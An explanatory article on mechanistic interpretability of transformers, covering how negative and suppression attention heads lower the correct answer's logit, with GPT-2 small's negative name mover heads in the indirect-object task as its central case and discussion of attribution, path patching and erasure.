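# Attention heads that lower the correct answer: negative and suppression heads in transformer circuits

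## What attention heads add to a language model's prediction

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Given a stretch of text, it scores every piece of text that could come next by adding up contributions from many separate parts. Some of these parts are attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the computation inside a trained network, have traced individual predictions back to individual heads. Many of the heads that matter for a prediction raise the correct answer's score, but some reliably lower it.

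### From text to scores

A language model works on tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. A common word and the space before it usually form one token, while a rarer word may be split into several. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which is a single token when it follows a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space before it.

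The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position. The stream has hundreds of numbers per position in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. A layer can't overwrite what is already there, so to erase something it has to add its negative.

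So the stream at the end of the model is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out in roughly this form:

final stream = token and position vector + (attention output + MLP output) for layer 1 + the same for layer 2, and so on

The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the stream at each position separately. Each layer's attention output is itself a sum with one term per head. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 terms in its sum come from heads. Researchers refer to head 7 of layer 10 as 10.7 or L10H7. Both counts start from zero, so 11.10 is in the last layer. The names are not decimals, so 10.1 and 10.10 are different heads.

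To make a prediction, the model rescales the stream's final vector and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which holds one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its *logit*. The size of the rescaling depends on the whole stream, but for any given text it mostly multiplies every term by the same factor, so the terms still add.

A function called *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

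probability of token i = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit of j) over all tokens j

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. If one token's logit exceeds another's by g, the first token is exp(g) times as probable as the second. Researchers therefore often measure how strongly a model favours one token over another by the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

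Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, 0.7 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a confident mistake adds far more loss than a hesitant one.

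### Where a head attends and what it writes

Each head does two jobs, using a separate pair of weight matrices for each. The first is to determine which positions the head takes information from. The head computes a *query* vector from the residual stream at the current position, and a *key* vector from the stream at that position and each earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key is a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and a head *attends* to a token when it gives that token's position a large weight. Elhage and colleagues call the product of the query and key weight matrices the *QK circuit*.

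The other job settles what the head adds to the stream once it attends somewhere. A fixed matrix W_OV, the product of the head's "value" and "output" weights, transforms the stream at each source position into a vector of the same size, and the head adds up those vectors in proportion to its attention:

head's output at position t = sum over positions s of (attention from t to s) × W_OV × (stream at s)

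This is the *OV circuit*. For speed, real implementations weight the value vectors first and apply the output matrix afterwards, which gives the same result. McCormick (2025) finds it clearer to think of the weighting as the last step. In that order, each source token first produces a message, and the attention pattern then determines how much of each message arrives.

Attention weights are never negative, so attending more strongly makes the effect of a given message larger but can't flip its direction. Whether a head raises or lowers a token's logit depends on what its OV circuit writes.

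Because the same stream feeds both circuits, one can ask how separate they are. Elhage and colleagues answer with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every head's attention pattern, and then run it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In the simplified models they studied, which had attention layers and no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and one can read off what each head contributes. In a model with MLPs, the full computation is no longer linear, but each head's output still splits in the same way.

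One common kind of head is the *induction head*. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a head that, in a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raises that token's logit. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head promotes "sat".

### A task with a known answer

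To say that a head helps or hurts, one needs a prediction with a correct answer. The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who gave GPT-2 small sentences like

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

and looked at its prediction for the next word. The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, which they abbreviate to IO. "John" is the subject, and he appears twice: S1 is the first mention and S2 the second. The final token, here "to", is the END position, and the prediction comes from the stream at that point. A simple procedure solves the task. List the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

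The sentences came from 15 templates, filled in with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object was a single token so that positions would line up across sentences. The order of the two names in the opening clause varied, so always choosing the first name would not have worked.

GPT-2 small does this well. Over 100,000 such sentences, it gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The mean probability of the indirect object was 49%. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it can be large even when other words are likely. For a sentence at both averages, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", which has a probability of a little over 1%, and nearly half of the probability goes to other words.

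There is also some evidence that the model relies on the repetition of the subject. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions the indirect object a second time, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John hands something over, so that both names occurred twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the subject above the indirect object in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, performance improved slightly, so the added text itself did not cause the drop.

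### Circuits and ablation

A *circuit* is the subgraph of a model's computation that carries out a task like this one. Its nodes are heads, MLPs or other units, and its edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the model still does the task.

*Ablation*, or knockout, means switching off a component, and its effect depends on what replaces the component's output. *Zero ablation* sets the output to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the average output as a constant background, so removing it can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and instead used *mean ablation*, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes the information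 that varies between texts and keeps what is constant. If a head's output encodes both that a name comes next and that the name is Mary, mean ablation removes the second fact and keeps the first.

The choice of reference texts determines what counts as constant. Averages over the indirect-object sentences would still contain the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the clue that identifies the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name is repeated and none is the obvious answer. They also averaged within each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. An ablation result always depends on choices like these, so interpreting a reported drop in logit difference requires knowing what the researchers put in the head's place.

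### The simple picture

Put together, these ideas suggest a simple account of attention heads, which comes down to three claims:

(a) Heads move information to where it is needed.

(b) What they write supports the right answer.

(c) Removing an important head makes the model worse.

Much of this account goes back to Elhage and colleagues, but they state only the first claim explicitly, and their evidence comes from very small models.

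They describe moving information as the fundamental action of an attention head, and claim (a) is well supported. A model with no attention layers has only the current token to use at each position, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In the store sentence it would have to predict the name from the word "to". Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that carry information across positions, so if "Mary" is to influence the prediction at END, some head must move that information there. Barez and colleagues still describe attention in these terms in 2026. The prediction also depends on the MLPs. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all of GPT-2 small's MLPs except the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, and the model favoured the wrong name.

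The evidence for claim (b) is narrower. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models devote a large share of their capacity to copying, meaning that when the head attends to a token, it raises that token's logit. To count copying heads, they multiplied out the whole path from an input token, through the OV circuit, to the logits, and examined the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. A positive eigenvalue means, very roughly, that a group of tokens raise one another's logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. Elhage and colleagues did not treat the measure as proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should be copying.

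Copying a token helps only when that token is the right answer, so even a useful head will sometimes raise a wrong one. For example, a head that attends to "keep" and raises both "mind" and "bay" helps with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the token the head attends to determines what it writes, and the token it attends from affects only how strongly it writes it. The same head must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and saw them frequently. The errors fit claim (b) well enough if the claim is about averages, meaning that training keeps the head because it is right more often than it is wrong.

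The best early evidence for claim (c) concerns induction heads. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start. When they knocked out induction heads in small models, this advantage shrank greatly. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Claim (c) also depends on the rest of the model carrying on as before once the head is gone. This has to be checked in each case, because an ablation changes the stream that every later layer reads.

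The 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some attention heads delete information from the residual stream to free up space, perhaps only under certain conditions. Space is scarce because far more components write to the stream than it has dimensions. These heads attend mostly to the current token, and their OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues, so they read something in the stream and write back its negative. This is compatible with claim (b), because deleting used information need not lower the score of any word the model is about to predict. The claim is harder to reconcile with two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and lower the score of that name.

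## What a negative direct effect is

A head can influence a prediction directly, by adding a vector to the residual stream that contributes to the logits, and indirectly, because later heads and MLPs take that vector as input and may change their own output in response. To claim that a head lowers the score of "Mary", one has to separate its direct contribution from the effect of those later changes. The vocabulary for this distinction comes from causal inference, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) explains how it applies to language models.

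### Direct, indirect and total effect

Choose a number computed from the logits, such as the logit difference, and call it Y. Then replace one head's output with some other vector, such as zero or an average. The effects are:

total effect = (Y with the head replaced and everything later recomputed) − (Y in the normal run)

direct effect = (Y with the head replaced and everything else as in the normal run) − (Y in the normal run)

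indirect effect = (Y with the head's own output intact and everything later as in the replaced run) − (Y in the normal run)

*Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that continue sequences such as the days of the week, describes how to measure a head's effects by replacing its output. For the direct effect, the model runs normally, and at the very end the head's output is subtracted from the stream and the replacement is added. For the indirect effect, the model runs with the replacement in place, so that later components respond to it, and the original output is swapped back in at the end. For the total effect, the replacement stays in throughout. If the final rescaling stays fixed, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

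A head can have a direct effect only if it writes at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the store sentence, what a head writes at the second "John" reaches the prediction only if another head moves it to END, so its effect is entirely indirect, even if the task depends heavily on it.

A head's direct and total effects can differ a lot. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for the 45 components with the largest direct effects when the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They were only loosely correlated. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while one head had an unusually large total effect because it acted mainly through later heads. A head can even have a negative direct effect on the correct answer and still help overall, if its positive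 indirect effect is larger.

The signs in these formulas describe what happens when a head's output is removed. Removing a helpful head lowers Y, so McGrath and colleagues report its effect as a negative number. In the phrase "negative head", the sign refers instead to the head's own contribution, which lowers Y, so removing it raises Y. Most other work on such heads follows this second convention.

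### Direct logit attribution

The simplest way to measure a direct effect requires no intervention. Because the final stream is a sum, one can take a single head's term and pass it through the last steps of the model alone. For the logit difference, this gives:

contribution of head h = (1/σ) × (G × output of h at END) · (U_correct − U_wrong)

Here U_correct and U_wrong are the unembedding matrix's output vectors for the two tokens. The final normalisation divides the stream by σ, then multiplies each dimension by a fixed weight, and G is the set of these weights. Before dividing, GPT-2 also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which one can do for each term separately. The dot product is positive if the head's output points more towards the correct token than the wrong one, and negative if it points the other way.

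This is *direct logit attribution*. McGrath and colleagues show why it measures the direct effect. If σ keeps its value from the normal run, the logits are linear in the outputs of the heads and MLPs, so replacing a head's output changes a logit by exactly the new output's attribution minus the old one's. If the replacement is zero, the direct effect is the attribution with its sign reversed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the method does not capture indirect effects. Measuring those requires an intervention.

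In a real run, σ would change too. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) tested how much this matters for individual MLP neurons by removing each one twice, once with σ free to change and once with σ fixed. For randomly selected neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For entropy neurons, however, the effect with σ fixed was sometimes only a small fraction of the total, because these neurons act mostly by changing σ. The same mechanism can distort ablations of heads. Zeroing a head's output changes the size of the residual stream and therefore every logit, which can reverse the apparent result.

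### Path patching, step by step

Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with an intervention they called *path patching*. It pairs each original sentence with a new one that has three unrelated names, like the sentences they averaged over for mean ablation. To measure the direct effect of a head h on the logits:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every component.
2. Go back to the original sentence. Set h to its output on the new sentence, and freeze every other head at its output on the original.
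3. Run the model with these settings, recomputing the MLPs and the normalisation steps.
4. Save the final state of the residual stream from this run.
5. Run the model once more on the original sentence, put the saved state in place of the final stream, and read off the logits.

The result is the change in logit difference from the normal run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A head has a positive direct effect if patching it lowers the logit difference, since this means the head was supporting the correct name, and a negative direct effect if patching it raises the logit difference. In GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 have positive direct effects, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 have negative direct effects.

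The algorithm defines "direct" a little more broadly than the definition above. Freezing the other heads blocks every route through them, but the MLPs are not frozen, so a route from h through an MLP to the logits still counts as direct. In principle, a head could have a positive attribution and a negative path-patching result if the later MLPs more than cancel its contribution.

Path patching has the advantage of comparing two complete sets of logits, each passed through the model's normalisation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prefer it for this reason. They studied how GPT-2 completes a span of years with a later end year, and reproduced all their attribution results, for heads as well as MLPs, by patching direct paths. So the two methods can agree well, at least on that task.

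Other studies patch in the opposite direction. They start from a corrupted prompt and restore a head's output from the original one, so a helpful head raises the score. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) measures direct effects this way, so a positive number means the head supports the correct answer. Comparing signs across papers therefore requires checking which run each paper started from.

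### An example with three heads

Suppose the model chooses among "Mary", "John", and a third word that stands for the rest of the vocabulary, and "Mary" is correct. All three start with a logit of 0. Head A adds 3 to Mary's logit, head B subtracts 1 from Mary's logit, and head C subtracts 2 from each name's logit. The table shows the result with all three heads and with each one removed in turn.

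| Heads present | Mary | John | Other word | Logit difference (Mary − John) | Probability of Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 47% |
| B and C | −3 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 4% |
| A and C | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 71% |
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 79% |

Head B has a negative direct effect by either measure. Without it, the logit difference rises from 2 to 3 and Mary's probability from 47% to 71%. Head C has no effect on the logit difference because it lowers both names' logits equally, so Mary remains about 7.4 times as probable as John without it. But C lowers the probability of Mary, the correct name, more than B does. Without C, that probability would be 79%.

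Whether C counts as a negative head depends on what we want to explain. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the logit difference partly because it ignores heads like C, which make names in general more or less likely. That helps when studying how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. But someone using the logit difference to study why the model gives the right name a probability of only 47% would miss the main cause.

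Changing the comparison token has the same result as changing the measure. If Mary is compared with the other word instead of John, C contributes −2 to the logit difference. One could also use Mary's logit alone, but then a head that lowered every token's logit by 2 would score −2 without changing the output probabilities. McGrath and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

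The logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that subtracts 1 from the logit of any repeated name. In the store sentence it lowers John's logit, which adds 1 to the logit difference in Mary's favour. The component therefore has a positive direct effect on this task even though it suppresses a token.

### What can change the sign

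Whether a negative head is detected can depend on the measure. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which changed the correct answer, and then restored one head's original output at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. They detected both 10.7 and 11.10 when they measured the logit difference, but missed 11.10 when they measured the probability of the original answer.

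In the corrupted run, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Detection required a drop of about 0.027, and head 11.10 missed that threshold with a drop of 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and neither negative head was detectable by probability, though both were still detectable by logit difference. These experiments measured total effects, but a negative direct effect can't lower a near-zero probability by much either.

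Accuracy and the logit difference can also move in opposite directions. Wang (2026) gave the 410-million-parameter Pythia model a task with two possible labels and switched off a group of heads, some supporting and some opposing the correct label. The average log-probability difference between the labels, which equals the logit difference, fell by 0.14, but accuracy rose from 55.6% to 64.0%. This can happen because a small change is enough to correct an answer when the two labels are nearly tied, while a large drop on other examples can lower the average without changing any answers.

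A head's direct effect also depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the head's output. Direct logit attribution in effect uses a baseline of zero. Suppose the baseline is instead head B's average output over some reference texts, and B lowers Mary's logit by 1 in the normal run but by 2 on average over those texts. Replacing B's output with the average then lowers Mary's logit by 1 compared with the normal run, so B now counts as raising it. If B also lowers Mary's logit by exactly 1 on the reference texts, its direct effect is zero.

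An unsuitable baseline can also make a helpful head look harmful. Head 0.10 of GPT-2 small helps the model detect that a name occurs twice. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the vector for the second "John", 0.10 appeared to hurt performance, but not when they replaced that "John" with another name. They found that the noise largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern, so they were no longer testing the mechanism that operates on ordinary text.

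Finally, the sign depends on the prompts. A head that always subtracts 1 from the "Mary" logit opposes the answer when Mary is correct and supports it when Mary is the wrong name. The sign can also change between tasks. Wang (2026) found a group of heads that opposed the correct label on one task but supported correct antonyms on another. A claim that a head is negative is therefore incomplete unless it names the task, the comparison token and the baseline.

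### Heads that erase

Even with all of these settled, a negative direct effect may have little to do with the answer. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some heads delete old information from the residual stream. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case of this in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

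They define *erasure* as a sequence of events. One component writes a vector to the stream, others read it, and a later component reads it too and writes its negative. To track how much of a vector b is present in another vector a, they use the *projection ratio*:

projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

A ratio of 1 means a contains all of b, 0 means it contains none, and a negative ratio means a points partly in the opposite direction to b. Janiak and colleagues computed this ratio between the residual stream and each component's output on 300 random samples of the training data.

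The output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, stood out. Its ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote and stayed there through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2 wrote. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote against L0H2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it.

To check that these six heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the stream that the heads used to compute their values, leaving everything else unchanged. The ratio after the layer then stayed at 0.91. The erasing heads' own ratios went to about zero, so they wrote against L0H2's output only when their value input included it.

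An erasing head can get a negative attribution without computing anything about either token, because almost any vector in the residual stream overlaps somewhat with U_correct − U_wrong, if only by accident. Suppose L0H2's output happens to add 1 to the logit difference on some prompt. A head that writes back 90% of that vector with the opposite sign then contributes −0.9. On another prompt, the accidental overlap may favour the wrong token, and the same head then appears to help.

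Janiak and colleagues measured this on the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 text samples, counting only the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2. The contributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads removed about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

They then built four prompts to show how misleading the attribution could be. They looked for tokens whose output vectors lined up with what L0H2 writes, and made each one the natural next word. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". L0H2 received a substantial share of the attribution for preferring "bottom" to "top". But when the researchers fed L0H2 unrelated text 300 times, its attribution hardly changed. The same test greatly changed the attribution of other heads that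 had scored highly on these prompts. L0H2 was writing much the same vector whatever the text, and the researchers had chosen the prompts to match that vector.

The attribution is arithmetically correct, because L0H2's vector and the erasers' vectors are all terms in the final sum, and each has the direct effect that the formula gives. But it is a mistake to interpret one term without the other that cancels it. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy equation, y = x + f(x), where f(x) = −x. However large x is, setting it to zero leaves y unchanged.

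This study covers one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues leave open how far it generalises. Other evidence suggests that cancellation is common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a preprint covering 18 models, Oskin (2026) split each prediction into contributions from single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. The contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution for it. Oskin attributes most of this to maintaining the residual stream. He also searched for components that suppress one particular rival token, and found none whose effect on that rival differed from their effect on any other token. But he removed only eight components at a time, and a single head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels, so the result does not rule out suppression by whole heads.

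### Telling erasure from suppression

On a single prompt, an erasing head and a suppressing head can have the same negative attribution. The easiest way to tell them apart is to vary the correct answer. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing many prompts with different correct next tokens, because accidental overlaps then tend to cancel in the average. A head whose average stays strongly negative as the answers change must be using information about the answer.

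The direction of a head's output also helps distinguish an eraser from a head that suppresses a particular token. An eraser's output points against the whole vector that some earlier component wrote, so its projection ratio with that vector is clearly negative. If a head suppresses "Mary", its output should point against the output vector for "Mary" and should change when the name changes.

Removing the earlier component from the head's input, as Janiak and colleagues did, shows whether the head depends on it. This test isn't enough on its own, because a suppressing head may also need input from earlier components to determine which token to lower. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when a later component partly cancels an earlier one, ordinary patching can give the same result as when the earlier one acts only through the later one. Path patching distinguishes the two cases by patching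 the direct path from the earlier component to the output, which has an effect only in the first case.

The two descriptions sometimes fit the same component. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model often lowered the score of the most likely next token on prompts about facts. When they removed an attention layer that had promoted the token, the MLPs lowered its score less. They call this erasure, but if an earlier vector mainly promotes one token, deleting part of that vector has the same effect as suppressing the token. McGrath and colleagues left open whether these components recalibrate the model's predictions over a wider range of tokens.

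## Negative name mover heads in the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues came across the two negative heads in GPT-2 small while looking for the heads that produce the right answer. They traced the computation backwards from the logits, first path-patching each head's direct route from END, the final "to", to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. The five with the strongest direct effects were 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which sharply lowered the logit difference when patched, and 10.7 and 11.10, which sharply raised it.

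A head's negative effect could mean that it suppresses a name or that it erases old information, so the next step was to examine the content of each head's output.

### The copy score

Wang and colleagues started with the three helpful heads, which attend from END to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. If these heads copy whichever name they attend to, more attention to a name should go with a larger output in that name's direction. To test this, the researchers compared each head's attention to a name with the dot product of the head's output and the name's output vector on 500 sentences. The correlation was above 0.81, and the researchers called the heads *name movers*.

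A correlation on one kind of sentence doesn't show that a head copies names in general. For that, Wang and colleagues computed a *copy score* from the head's OV matrix:

1. Take the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first layer's MLP.
2. Multiply it by the OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Multiply by the unembedding matrix and apply the final normalisation, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
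4. Check whether the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

The copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples in which a name passed through a head's OV matrix appears among the top five output logits. All three name movers score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are called *negative name mover heads* because they share the properties of name movers but write in the opposite direction. They usually lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues measured this by repeating the copy score calculation with the negative of the OV matrix. Flipping the sign reverses the ranking of the tokens, so a name that reaches the top five is one of the five tokens, out of some 50,000 in the vocabulary, that the real head would lower most. The *negative copy score*, the share of names that reach the top five, is 98% for these heads and 12% for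 an average head.

A low copy score does not by itself imply a high negative copy score, because a head whose output has little to do with the name it attends to scores low on both. The average head also scores low on both.

The negative copy score also makes simple erasure an unlikely explanation. The calculation uses the residual stream at the name's own position, very early in the model, so it doesn't depend on anything the name movers write at END. The head's output changes with the name and points against that name's output vector, as expected of a head that suppresses particular tokens.

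The score assumes full attention on the name, so it can't explain why head 10.7 attends to "Mary" rather than "John", a question that the later account of copy suppression addresses. It also ranks tokens without measuring how much each token's logit changes, so a head with a perfect score could still have little effect on the output.

Ablation shows that these two heads lower the logit difference. Wang and colleagues isolated the circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it, then removed heads from what was left. Removing 10.7 after 11.10 raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07, and removing 11.10 after 10.7 raised it from 3.27 to 4.07. The larger increase, 0.94, multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.6. These are total effects, but the indirect part is limited because 11.10 is in the last layer, where no later head can respond to it, and only heads in that layer can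 respond to 10.7.

### Following the sentence through the circuit

The 2022 preprint lists 26 heads in seven classes. Each head matters at one position in the sentence, and the 26 make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The abstract that Wang and colleagues published at ICLR in 2023 gives 28 heads, still in seven classes. They had also given 28 in a 2022 workshop abstract, so the number may be left over from an earlier draft.

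In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit begins at "went", the word after the first "John". There, two *previous token heads*, 2.2 and 4.11, attend one position back and write information about "John" into the residual stream.

Two classes of head detect the repetition at the second "John". The *duplicate token heads*, 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0, attend to the first "John". The *induction heads*, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9, attend to "went", which they find using what the previous token heads wrote there. Induction heads usually promote the token they attend to, but here their output signals that "John" has occurred before and where. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurrier attention patterns than the other four.

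The remaining classes act at "to". Four *S-inhibition heads*, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, attend to the second "John" and move information about the repetition to END. The three name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit, while the two negative name movers lower it. Eight *backup name movers* contribute little in a normal run but take over when the regular name movers are removed.

At the second "John", the duplicate token and induction heads pass later heads information about where the name first occurred, and hardly any about which name it is. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' output from sentences where the first "John" stood in the other position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the output came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions, the drop was less than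 8% as large.

The evidence for some parts of this account is weaker than the copy scores. Wang and colleagues did not check the weights to confirm that the duplicate token heads compare tokens as proposed, and they did not work out how the induction heads produce a location signal. Their analysis of a larger model, GPT-2 medium, was only preliminary. They again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the logits, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

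### Why S-inhibition heads are different

Negative name movers differ from S-inhibition heads, although the two are easy to confuse because both seem to suppress a name. A negative name mover lowers the logit of the name it attends to, which on this task is usually the correct one. An S-inhibition head steers the attention of later heads away from the repeated name, which helps the model answer correctly.

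Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by asking what controls the name movers' attention. They path-patched each earlier head's route into the name movers' query vectors, leaving its other routes unchanged, and measured the logit difference. The difference fell significantly when they patched head 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

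| Heads | Attend from END mainly to | What they write | What changes | Effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | "Mary" | A vector towards "Mary" | Mary's logit rises | Positive, direct |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | "Mary" | A vector against "Mary" | Mary's logit falls | Negative, direct |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | The second "John" | Which name to avoid, and where it first occurred | Name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary" | Positive, mainly through the name movers |

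The isolated circuit barely preferred "Mary" when its four S-inhibition heads were ablated, with a logit difference of 0.24. The difference was 4.07 when its two negative name movers were ablated instead.

S-inhibition heads send a *token signal*, which identifies the repeated name, and a *position signal*, which identifies where that name first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences, recorded the S-inhibition heads' outputs, and inserted them into the run on the original sentence. For example, replacing all the names with random ones while keeping the pattern of repetition leaves the position signal correct but makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping the two names in the opening clause reverses the position signal but leaves the token signal unchanged.

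| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Irrelevant token signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These are logit differences, and a simple formula comes close to all six:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an irrelevant one and −1 for a reversed one. The mean error is 7% of the original logit difference. Position matters more than twice as much as the identity of the name. The position signal also seems to be relative. Lengthening the start of the sentence in the patched-in runs barely changed the logit difference when the distance between the two mentions of "John" stayed the same.

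Reversing both signals in the S-inhibition heads' output makes the model prefer "John" nearly as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". The name movers still copy whichever name they attend to, but they now attend to the first "John".

The two classes aren't completely separate. After Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, some S-inhibition heads were among those with a positive direct effect on the logit difference. That effect still favors the correct answer, and these heads mainly influence attention.

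S-inhibition heads also appear to influence the negative name movers. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split GPT-2 small's weight matrices into thousands of small components. Each component reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, so one can check where one head's output lines up with what a later head reads. They found that components of the S-inhibition head 8.6 feed the queries of both the name movers and the negative name movers. Deleting one pair of components from the part of 8.6 that sets its attention largely removed its usual attention to the repeated name.

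If S-inhibition head 8.6 steers the name movers and the negative name movers in the same direction, then the signal that directs the name movers' attention to "Mary" also helps direct the negative name movers' attention there. This would partly explain why their attention patterns are similar. It would also make the benefit of S-inhibition a net effect, because the same signal guides both heads that raise Mary's logit and heads that lower it.

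### The odd backup head 9.7

Head 9.7 is one of the eight backup name movers, but it doesn't fit that class. Wang and colleagues report in their appendix that it attends to the second "John" and "writes negatively", so it lowers a name's logit as 10.7 does. Because "John" is the wrong answer, 9.7 helps the task, much like the component that Heimersheim and Nanda imagined.

The ablation results are consistent with this. After the researchers removed the name movers and several other backup heads from the isolated circuit, removing head 9.7 as well lowered the logit difference from 0.95 to 0.81.

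The preprint's main text seems to describe the same head differently. It gives no head numbers there, but by elimination 9.7 must be the one that "seems to track and copy subjects of clauses", and copying "John" would lower the logit difference. Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate the backup heads thoroughly, so it is probably best not to draw strong conclusions about 9.7.

### Hedging as a possible explanation

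It is not obvious why training would leave a model with two strong heads that lower the correct name's logit. Wang and colleagues suggested that the negative name movers might help the model "hedge" by keeping it from being so confident in a name that a mistake would produce a very high loss.

Lowering a model's confidence reduces its average loss only if the model is wrong often enough. Suppose a model has to choose between two names and gives one of them a probability of 99%. Its loss is 0.01 if that name is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. At 90%, the loss is 0.11 if the name is right and 2.3 if it is wrong. The lower probability adds about 0.1 to the loss on every correct prediction and removes about 2.3 on every mistake, so it reduces the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

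On the standard indirect-object sentences, GPT-2 small gives the wrong name the higher probability far less often than that, so in this simplified picture hedging would hurt more than it helps. But the model makes this mistake much more often when an extra sentence repeats the indirect object. A head that hedges could therefore make the model worse on the standard sentences and still reduce its loss over all its training text, if enough of that text is like the harder sentences.

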